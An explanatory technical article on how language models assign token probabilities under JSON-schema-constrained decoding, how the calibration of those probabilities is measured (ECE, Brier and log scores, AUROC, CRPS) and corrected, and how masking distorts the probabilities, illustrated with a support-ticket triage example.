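# Token probabilities in schema-constrained language models, and how training could calibrate them

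## What a schema-constrained model returns and what calibration means

A large language model is a program that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Most people know these models as chat assistants, but developers also build them into software, where the output usually goes to another program, such as a help-desk system that has to put an email in the right queue. Free prose is hard for a program to use, so developers make the model answer in a fixed structure, most often a record in JSON, a text format for named fields and their values. Many developers also want to know how much to trust each field. The model computes probabilities as it produces the record, and some users interpret these as its confidence. Whether they are right to do so depends on which events the probabilities describe.

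### From logits to a whole output

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the title of Einstein's German paper on mass and energy has 12 words and takes 27 tokens.

Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

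`p(token j) = exp(logit j) / sum over all tokens k of exp(logit k)`

The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Each of these is a token probability, the probability a model assigns to a possible next token given all the text before it. Programming interfaces usually report its logarithm, the "logprob". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", so "all" is about 1.35 times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

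A separate piece of code, the sampler, then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Most systems draw at random but first adjust the probabilities with a temperature τ, a number by which the sampler divides every logit before the softmax. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, which makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at τ = 1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities. The draws follow the model's own distribution only at τ = 1.

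The chosen token joins the text, and the network computes a fresh distribution for the next position. Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77 in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, so the probability of the two-word continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This is the chain rule, and it extends to outputs of any length:

`p(whole output) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 given token 1) × p(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …`

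The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities or, equivalently, its logprob is the sum of the token logprobs. Long outputs therefore have tiny probabilities. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.005, which reflects the many other ways to phrase the same thing at least as much as any doubt about the content.

### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a company wants a model to triage its support tickets. For each ticket it wants a short explanation in free text and then a verdict, urgent or not. It can write this down in JSON Schema, a language for describing the structure of JSON data:

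```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": { "type": "string" },
    "urgent": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["reason", "urgent"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A valid record would be `{"reason": "Payroll runs tonight and nobody can log in.", "urgent": true}`. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, the fields come out in the order in which the schema lists them. Because "reason" comes first, the model conditions on its own explanation when it generates the value of "urgent".

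Developers can ask for this format in the prompt, and that works most of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model the company had trained specifically on complicated schemas matched them in 93% of cases on its own benchmark. To reach 100%, OpenAI added schema-constrained generation, which requires every output to fit a declared structure.

The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that spell out every permitted string. For the ticket schema, leaving aside spaces, the rules are roughly these:

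```
ticket  →  {"reason": string, "urgent": boolean}
string  →  " any characters "
boolean →  true | false
```

OpenAI uses context-free grammars, in which a rule can refer to itself. Regular expressions are simpler and would be enough for the ticket schema, which is flat. But a schema for a web page allows boxes inside boxes to any depth, and regular expressions cannot in general track how many brackets are still open.

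Generation then runs as a loop, which *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents as a short algorithm. The grammar engine updates its record of where the output stands in the structure and computes a mask, a list marking which tokens could legally come next. The model computes its scores as usual, the software applies the mask, the sampler draws from the remaining tokens, and the new token is added to the output. The loop ends when the sampler draws the end-of-text marker. According to *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024), the engine applies the mask by setting the logit of every illegal token to minus infinity. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, the softmax gives those tokens zero probability and rescales the probabilities of the legal tokens to sum to one, keeping their proportions to one another.

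When the model fills in the schema for a support ticket, the number of tokens the mask allows varies widely from step to step. At the first step it allows only tokens that can open a JSON object, such as a brace or a brace joined to a quotation mark. The key "reason" has to follow. Inside the string, nearly the whole vocabulary is allowed (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1, an open model), because a string may contain almost any character. Once the model closes the string, the text is fixed until after `"urgent":`, where the model can only spell out `true` or `false`. Some engines insert fixed text directly instead of generating it, which is one reason Geng and colleagues found that constrained generation can be faster than ordinary generation.

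Token boundaries do not always line up with the boundaries of the grammar, which makes the engine harder to write. One token may contain both a closing quotation mark and the comma after it. The same string can also be split into tokens in more than one way. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening brackets in a row, which can be one token, two or three. The paper also said that its method would not work with services like OpenAI's, because they did not expose the distribution over the vocabulary. A year later, OpenAI was running the method itself. The open-source server vLLM and the hosting company Together AI also offer it.

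The guarantee covers form only. OpenAI warns that the values inside a valid record can still be wrong, and Together AI tells its users to expect, from a model that does not know the answer, "a confidently wrong answer" in a valid shape. The schema can even force the error. If a ticket consists of a blank email, the model must still produce `true` or `false`, because the company provided no third option. (Masking also changes the relative probabilities of whole records, a separate problem with its own literature.)

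### One record is one draw

The company gets back a record containing `"urgent": true`. The record is a single draw from a distribution or, under greedy decoding, the result of always taking the top token. Either way, it doesn't include a probability, so the company can't tell from the record whether the verdict would have been the same in every run or was almost as likely to be `false`. A user who wants a probability has to get it in some other way.

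If the interface returns token log probabilities (logprobs), one option is to look up the probability `true` had when it was sampled. That probability is conditional on the explanation the model had just written. Logprobs are not always available. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who wanted logprobs as a lightweight "confidence" signal for labels reported that GPT-5.1 returned them for free text but returned an empty list when a JSON schema was switched on. The older GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs at all.

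Without logprobs, the user can run the same ticket many times and count the answers. If 80 of 100 runs return `true`, the model's probability of answering `true` is about 0.8, give or take 0.08. This takes 100 calls, and the temperature has to be 1, because the count otherwise depends on the sampler's settings as well as the model. If `true` has a probability of 0.7 and `false` 0.3 at the point of decision, a sampler at temperature 0.5 in effect squares both numbers and rescales them, so `true` comes up 84% of the time.

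The user can also ask the model to state its confidence. Together AI suggests a schema with a category and a numeric "confidence" field, so that software can set aside the doubtful cases. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prompts the model for several candidate answers, including "None of the above", in a JSON array whose confidence scores must sum to 1. These numbers are stated probabilities, meaning that the model writes them as part of its output. It generates them token by token, like the rest of the record, and might write "0.8" on one run and "0.9" on another.

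### What the number could describe

These methods can give quite different numbers for the same ticket. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because a probability can describe what the model would write, whether its answer is correct, or how often some event happens in the world.

Suppose the company adds a field for whether the customer will cancel within a month, and that 30 in 100 customers with this kind of complaint do. The best yes-or-no answer is "no". It is right 70% of the time. A model that has learned to give the best answer may write "no" in 98 runs out of 100. So 0.98 describes the model's output, 0.70 describes the correctness of its answer and 0.30 describes the event, and all of them can be accurate at once. (For a question about a settled fact, such as the capital of France, there is no event to count, and only the output and its correctness are left.)

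*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes the same point with a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model completing a sentence about the toss will reflect how people write about coins, and models lean towards "heads" even for a fair one. A model predicting the toss should say "heads" every time. Neither behaviour gives the coin's actual bias. Text in general is a skewed sample of the world. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it. They regard much of the reported "overconfidence" of token probabilities as a category error, because there was no reason to expect token probabilities to match event probabilities.

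This warning is right, but the quantities do sometimes match. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to factual and mathematical questions and found that for some models the share of samples giving an answer was a good guide to the chance that the answer was right. Wagner and Abend themselves acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poor. We need experiments to tell whether a given number is a good guide to correctness.

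### Calibration

This match between probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers probability 0.8, about 80% of them are right. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration formally using the model's most probable answer to each question. If c is the probability of that answer, the model is calibrated when, for every value of c, the fraction of those answers that are right equals c. To check this on the support tickets, someone first has to decide what counts as right, perhaps the later judgment of an experienced agent. The company can then collect the tickets on which the model gave its verdict probability 0.8 and count how many verdicts the agent agrees with.

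Calibration does not guarantee that a system's probabilities are useful. If 60% of all tickets are urgent, a system that assigns `true` a probability of 0.6 on every ticket is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't help anyone sort urgent tickets from the rest.

Calibration is also a property of a model together with a set of questions. A single verdict is either right or wrong, so it cannot be right 80% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues write that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution" of questions. Suppose that among tickets scored 0.8, the model is right on 90% of those about outages and 70% of those about billing. With equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time and looks calibrated. If the company's customers change and three quarters of these tickets now concern billing, the same model with the same scores is right only 75% of the time. A vendor's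 claim that a model is calibrated therefore means little unless the vendor says which questions it covers.

Calibration also depends on how the developer trained the model. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Everything after that is post-training. Instruction tuning continues the next-token prediction on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference alignment raises the probability of responses that people (or other models) preferred and lowers that of the ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that a program can verify, such as the answer to a sum or output in the requested format. Pretraining pushes the model to match a whole distribution of text, whereas rewards are given for individual responses. As Wagner and Abend point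 out, a model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on the best response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Nakkiran and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, the base models were reliably calibrated and the instruction-tuned ones were not. The models that companies sell for filling in schemas are post-trained.

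## How calibration is measured and how a fixed model is recalibrated

To measure calibration, the support company needs the probability p that the model gave its verdict on each ticket and the outcome y, which is 1 if the experienced agent later agreed and 0 if not. The arithmetic is the same whether p came from logprobs, repeated runs or a "confidence" field. Suppose the company has both numbers for 200 tickets. The model gave its verdict a probability of 0.9 on 100 of them, and 80 of those verdicts were right. It gave 0.6 on the other 100, and 60 were right.

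### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Meteorologists have checked forecasts this way since at least 1920, grouping them by probability and tabulating how often the event happened in each group (Błasiok and Nakkiran, *Smooth ECE*, 2024). A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The company's diagram has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.8), so the model is overconfident when it gives 0.9.

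Most models produce many different probabilities, so analysts first sort the answers into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the average probability in its bin, because the middle of the bin is misleading if the answers bunch at one end. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

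```
conf(k) = average p of the answers in bin k
acc(k)  = share of the answers in bin k that are right
ECE     = sum over bins k of (n_k / N) × |acc(k) − conf(k)|
```

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. For the 200 tickets, ECE is ½ × |0.8 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05.

ECE is by far the most common calibration measure in the literature, as Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues note in *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024). Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, and researchers have been proposing about ten new ones a year. ECE depends on the choice of bins and the sample size as well as on the model, and much of this work tries to fix that.

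### How bins and small samples distort ECE

Suppose that 70 of the 100 verdicts at 0.6 had been right instead of 60. The model would then be underconfident by 0.1 on those tickets and overconfident by 0.1 on the other half, and ECE with two bins would be 0.1. With one wide bin, the average probability and the accuracy would both be 0.75, so ECE would be zero. Errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin, so wide bins make ECE too low.

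Small samples inflate ECE because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 10 answers in a bin a probability of 0.8 each, the share that are right will miss 0.8 by about 0.10 on average. With 100 answers the average miss is 0.03, and with 1,000 it is 0.01. A calibrated model whose 100 test answers are spread evenly over ten bins will therefore show an ECE of around 0.1. Narrower bins hide fewer errors but hold fewer answers each, so no width avoids both problems. Analysts can make the bins equal in width. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the alternative of giving each bin the same number of answers, which at least prevents nearly empty bins.

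An ECE without an error bar is therefore hard to interpret. Lane describes bootstrapping as one remedy, which involves drawing many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and measuring how much the metric varies. For a single bin, a direct calculation is enough. If the model's verdicts at 0.9 were right 90% of the time, the company would see 80 or fewer right out of 100 only about once in 500 tries, so the overconfidence is almost certainly real. With a large enough sample, any real model fails such a test, and the size of the gap is then more useful than the test result.

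ECE can also change sharply when the probabilities barely change. A model that gives 0.5 to every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. Suppose its probabilities shift to 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones. If a bin boundary lies at 0.5, one bin now contains only right answers and its neighbour only wrong ones, so ECE rises to 0.499. Removing the bins doesn't help, because each distinct probability then acts as its own bin.

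Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with smoothing. Each answer has an error, y − p, and their measure spreads this error over nearby probabilities with a bell curve K of width σ:

```
smECE(σ) = integral over t from 0 to 1 of
           | (1/N) × sum over answers i of K(t, p_i) × (y_i − p_i) |
```

Opposite errors at nearly the same probability now cancel, as they should. The definition also determines the width. Since smECE(σ) never rises as σ grows, it equals σ at exactly one width, and that value is the smooth ECE. In the nudged example it is about 0.02 instead of 0.499. Błasiok and Nakkiran also prove that a model's distance from perfect calibration (roughly, how far its probabilities would have to move on average) is at most twice its smooth ECE.

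Plain bins work well when a model gives only a few distinct probabilities. Błasiok and Nakkiran concede this for Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%, and the same is true of a "confidence" field with round values. For the company's 200 tickets, smooth ECE is 0.05, the same as ordinary ECE. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) also avoids choosing a width, by plotting the cumulative difference between predictions and outcomes.

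### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast, given the probability and what happened. The two most common rules for a yes-or-no outcome are:

```
Brier score = average of (p − y)²
log score   = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)
```

Lower Brier and log scores are better. On the 100 tickets at 0.9, the 80 right verdicts each contribute 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score and the 20 wrong ones each contribute 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.17. The tickets at 0.6 average 0.24, so the Brier score over all 200 is 0.205. The log score over the same 200 is 0.609. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 scores 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the log rule. At 1, a wrong answer's log score is infinite.

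(Published Brier scores do not all use the same scale. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, sum the squared errors over every possible outcome, which for a yes-or-no event gives twice the number here, and they attach a minus sign because they treat scores as rewards.)

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. They are in fact strictly proper, since any other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². Otherwise the penalty is p². So

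```
expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
                 = p² − 2pq + q
                 = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
```

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p < q and positive when p > q, so the minimum is again at p = q.

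Plausible rules can fail this test. One example from Gneiting and Raftery is the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 0.7, but 0.7 from reporting 1. The linear score therefore encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Statisticians developed the theory of proper rules in the 1970s for meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Developers of language models now also use these rules as training rewards.

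### Calibrated forecasts that are no use

The Brier score mixes calibration with something else, and a standard identity separates them. Write ȳ for the overall share of right answers, here 0.7. When all the answers in a group have the same probability,

```
Brier = ȳ(1 − ȳ)                                   uncertainty
        − sum over k of (n_k / N) × (acc(k) − ȳ)²   resolution
        + sum over k of (n_k / N) × (conf(k) − acc(k))²   reliability
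```

Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and depends only on how often the verdicts are right. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy. The groups at 0.8 and 0.6 each lie 0.1 from the average, so resolution is 0.01. Reliability is the squared calibration error, ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Despite the name, a lower value is better. The Brier score is 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205. If the company relabels every 0.9 as 0.8, the reliability term becomes zero and the score falls to 0.20.

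A constant forecast at the overall rate, here 0.7 for every ticket, is calibrated but useless for sorting tickets. Its resolution is zero and its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the original model's. But its ECE is zero, better than the original model's 0.05, so choosing between the two by ECE would mean choosing the constant forecast.

Weather forecasters call the constant forecast climatology. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) treat the goal of forecasting as making predictions as sharp, or concentrated, as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration plots in machine learning often leave out sharpness. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) plots calibration and sharpness together, and reports that recalibration methods are much harder to compare when sharpness is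 left out.

A separate measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), assesses only ranking. The curve plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than random. The company has 140 right verdicts and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. In 3,200 pairs the right verdict has a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and another 4,000 pairs are ties, so AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400 = 0.62.

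| Probabilities on the 200 tickets | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (relabelled) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 throughout | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |

Relabelling the confidence scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. A model can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives 0.51 to every right answer and 0.50 to every wrong one.

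Scores from different test sets are not directly comparable, because some sets have harder questions. A common adjustment is the skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the constant forecast's score. For the company it is 1 − 0.205/0.21, or about 0.02. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, so skill scores are better suited to reporting results than to use as training rewards.

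### Fields with several options, numbers and whole records

So far y has recorded whether the model's chosen answer was right. Top-answer calibration, which Lane calls the most common form, uses only this record, so it can miss large errors in the probabilities of the other answers. Suppose a field offers "billing", "outage" and "security breach", and the model always gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but breaches are three times as common as the model predicts. A company that escalates any ticket with a serious chance of a breach needs the breach probability to be accurate too.

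Class-wise calibration checks each option separately. Of all the tickets on which the model gave "security breach" a probability of 0.1, about 10% should be breaches. Full multi-class calibration is stricter because it checks the whole list of probabilities together. Among the tickets on which the model gave exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the three options must occur in those proportions. A model can be class-wise calibrated without being fully calibrated, since tickets with different lists can share the same 0.1 and their errors can cancel. Full calibration is also much harder to measure, because the data must cover a grid of possible lists instead of one row of bins per option.

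Numeric fields need other tools. Suppose the schema asks for the hours needed to resolve a ticket, and the company samples the field many times to get a distribution. Let F(x) be the share of that distribution at or below x. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the value of F at the true answer. If the forecasts are right, the truth falls in the lowest tenth of the distribution on a tenth of the tickets, in the next tenth on another tenth, and so on, so a histogram of PIT values is flat. (This holds exactly for continuous distributions. Whole-number fields need a small random adjustment.)

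A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for an ideal forecast. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds, each time drawing a mean μ from a normal distribution with variance 1 and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ. A climatological forecaster ignored it and gave the same wide distribution every time. Two others made deliberate errors, and one of these was either biased or wrong about the spread in every forecast. All four produced essentially flat histograms.

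The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, tells the first two apart. It is the Brier score for the event "the answer is at most t", added up over all thresholds t. Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that suits samples:

```
CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|
```

Here x is the true answer, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. If three runs give 2, 4 and 6 hours and the truth is 4, the first term is 1.33 and the second is 0.89, so CRPS is 0.44 hours. If all three runs give 6, CRPS is 2 hours, which is the ordinary absolute error. CRPS is a strictly proper scoring rule for forecasts with a finite mean. In the simulation, the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological forecaster, although their histograms are identical.

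Calibrating each field separately does not calibrate the whole record. Suppose half of all tickets are urgent and the same half concern outages. A model that gives each field a probability of 0.5 and treats the fields as independent is calibrated on both, but it gives "urgent outage" a probability of 0.25 when the true share is 0.5. A model can also overstate the correlation between fields. In *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026), models rated answers from 0 to 4 for correctness and helpfulness on HelpSteer, a data set with human ratings. The models were very likely to give the same number for both, whereas the human ratings were much less correlated. Anyone who acts on combinations of fields therefore has to check the calibration of those combinations. For numeric records, Gneiting and Raftery offer the energy score, which has the same form as CRPS but uses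 the distance between whole vectors.

### Changing the probabilities after the model has produced them

A company that rents a model through an API can't retrain it, but it can recalibrate the model's probabilities by applying a correction fitted on labelled examples. For example, if answers given a probability of 0.9 are correct 80% of the time, the correction changes 0.9 to 0.8. Histogram binning applies the same idea to all the probabilities by grouping them into bins and replacing each probability with the observed accuracy of its bin.

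Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number, the temperature T. A sampler does the same, but here the analyst chooses T to minimise the log score on the labelled examples and doesn't change the sampling. If only the final probabilities are available, their logarithms can be used in place of the logits. A single parameter can't correct every pattern of error. To lower 0.9 to 0.8, the company needs a T of about 1.6, but this also lowers the 0.6, which was already right, to 0.56. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a slope and an offset, so it could lower 0.9 to 0.8 and keep 0.6 unchanged.

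Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original probability should never map to a lower corrected one. Among the step functions that meet this condition, it finds the one with the smallest squared error. It does this by sorting the answers by probability and merging neighbouring groups whenever their accuracies are in the wrong order. If the answers at 0.6 are right 60% of the time and an equal number at 0.7 are right 55% of the time, both get 0.575. Because the method is so flexible, each step needs enough examples to avoid fitting noise.

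For a field with several options, Dirichlet calibration takes the logarithms of all the probabilities, multiplies them by a matrix, adds an offset, and puts the result through a softmax. The matrix lets the probability of one option affect the correction of another. With five options, the method has 30 parameters to fit, while temperature scaling has one.

### A small language model as the calibrator

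All of these methods use only the probabilities. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which also uses the question, for forecasts of yes-or-no events. A large model first generates a probability. A much smaller one, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, then takes the question and that probability as input and outputs a distribution over the event's true probability. The distribution is a mixture of five Beta distributions, which are flexible curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast.

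The training loss has two parts. The first is the log score of the predicted Beta distribution's mean against the outcome. This part alone can't determine the spread, because a narrow distribution and a wide one with the same mean get the same loss. So Dai and colleagues added a second term that pulls the distribution towards a histogram of human forecasts. For the forecasting site Metaculus, the histogram shows how much individual forecasters disagreed. For the prediction market Polymarket, it shows how the price moved over time, which is a less direct measure of disagreement.

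They collected 11,355 resolved questions and split them by date, training on those resolved before April 2025 and testing on 1,614 resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on questions from the months in between. They then tried everything on 3,208 questions from a third site, Kalshi, without refitting. The results for Qwen3-32B, an open model, were these:

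| Method | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Brier (Kalshi) | ECE (Kalshi) | AUROC (Kalshi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.661 | 0.251 | 0.148 | 0.651 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.651 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.686 | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.658 |

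On the main test set, the calibrator has the best Brier score and ranking, while isotonic regression has a slightly better ECE. On forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, the calibrator does best on all three measures, reducing the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and ECE from 0.104 to 0.027.

These gains look smaller when compared with a constant forecast. In the main test set, 83% of the events did not happen. Someone who knew this and answered 0.17 every time would have had a Brier score of 0.141, better than the stated probabilities of either model and about equal to Qwen3-32B after Platt scaling. Much of the gain from recalibration here came from moving the forecasts towards "no". The calibrator's results beat the constant forecast, so it adds some information. The average human forecast scored 0.061, although part of that lead may come from timing, since market prices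 keep adjusting to news until a question closes.

Questions with high variance had larger errors on average, whereas the large models' stated confidence in their own forecasts predicted error poorly.

### Calibrating for a particular decision

Whether a calibration error matters depends on how the probability is used. If the company accepts every verdict, correcting 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing. But suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and a human check costs 0.15. The company should then accept a verdict only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.15. It accepts verdicts with a stated probability of 0.9, but because only 80% of them are right, each costs 0.2 on average, 0.05 more than a check. These are half the tickets, so miscalibration wastes 0.025 per ticket overall.

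Tomov and colleagues make this wasted cost their measure, the task calibration error, or TCE. Let q be the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and let f(q) be the actual frequencies of those answers across all the questions on which it gives q. Then

```
TCE = average over questions of
      [ expected loss of the best choice under q
        − expected loss of the best choice under f(q) ]
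```

with both losses calculated from the true frequencies f(q). The result is in the units of the loss, so a TCE of 0.083 on a multiple-choice test means 8.3 percentage points of avoidable error.

The method, task calibration, follows from the definition. It samples the model 20 times per question, converts each free-text reply into one of the permitted answers, and counts the answers to estimate q. A Dirichlet map fitted on labelled questions approximates f. The system then returns the answer with the lowest expected loss under f(q). For ratings scored by absolute error, this is the median, which may not be the most probable rating. If the map is exact, no other rule that uses only q can achieve a lower average loss, because this one already picks the answer with the lowest true average loss for each q.

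In tests on four open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the method usually gave the best results. For Qwen3-30B, it reduced the average error in rating the similarity of two sentences on a five-point scale from 1.18 to 0.67, and raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 78.5% to 88.3%. The map's only input is the probabilities of the letters (a) to (d), so it must have corrected a mismatch between the letters the model rated most probable and the correct ones. Temperature scaling did not change accuracy, because it never changes which option is most probable.

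Some of the gains come only from abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions where the system may abstain, the fitted map made three of the four models abstain every time, which raised their scores from between −0.10 and −0.20 to zero. This is another case of the constant forecast. It adds nothing to a model's knowledge, but it is the right policy when the model's probabilities carry too little information.

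Tomov and colleagues also found that TCE predicted how much each task would gain from recalibration and that ECE mostly did not. This is not very surprising, since TCE is by definition the loss that perfect recalibration would remove. But TCE is hard to estimate for records with several fields. Two ratings from 0 to 4 have 25 possible combinations, and a grid over their probabilities with four divisions per dimension would need 4²⁴ cells, far more than any data set could fill. For Qwen3-30B on the two HelpSteer ratings, one estimator gave a TCE of 1.45 and another gave 0.16. Recalibration reduced the combined error by 0.90, from 2.11 to 1.21, and a developer could not have accurately predicted this improvement from either estimate.

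### What recalibration cannot do

Recalibration needs many examples with known answers. To estimate the accuracy of a single bin near 0.8 to within 0.05 either way, the company needs about 250 labelled tickets in that bin. The examples must also come from the population on which it will use the model. For example, Platt scaling and isotonic regression both reduced ECE on questions like those they were fitted to, but increased it on Kalshi questions. After Platt scaling, Qwen3-32B's Brier score on Kalshi was 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 obtained by answering 0.5 to every question. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator performed better there, perhaps because it takes the text of the new questions as input, but results from one new site are weak evidence that it would do so everywhere.

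A correction that keeps probabilities in order also cannot improve the ranking. If one answer has a higher probability than another before the correction, its probability is higher or equal afterwards, so every pair that AUROC counts either keeps its order or becomes a tie. In the table for Qwen3-32B, for example, AUROC is 0.661 both before and after Platt scaling. Temperature scaling on three or more options is a partial exception, because the new top probability also depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other options.

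Better ranking requires new information. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator raised AUROC to 0.686 by using the question together with the large model's forecast. Its AUROC was only 0.650 without any initial forecast, and 0.744 with forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4. Task calibration can also reorder answers, but Tomov and colleagues found no consistent benefit. After recalibration, the expected loss predicted which answers were wrong better on some tasks and worse on others.

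## How masking against a schema changes the probabilities

Suppose a model is filling in the "urgent" field of a support ticket. It gives `true` a probability of 0.45 and `false` 0.05, and the remaining 0.50 is spread over tokens that would break the schema. After masking, `true` has 0.90 and `false` has 0.10. Without the mask, the model would have written `true` less than half the time, despite the confident-looking 0.90.

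### What the lost probability can mean

The retained mass is the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens before masking, and the lost mass is the rest. Both are 0.50 here. If `true` had a probability of 0.0009 and `false` had 0.0001, masking would still give `true` a probability of 0.90, although the model would almost never have written either without the mask. For this reason, *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) generates outputs under a mask but scores them with the unmasked probabilities.

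Some lost mass comes only from formatting. The forbidden tokens might include `True` with a capital letter, or a line break where the grammar allows none. The rescaled numbers are a fair summary as long as the discarded forms favour the two answers in the same ratio as the allowed tokens do, but they may not. If the lost mass included 0.10 on "yes" and 0.40 on "no", the model's total probability for an urgent verdict would be 0.55, but the probability after masking would still be 0.90.

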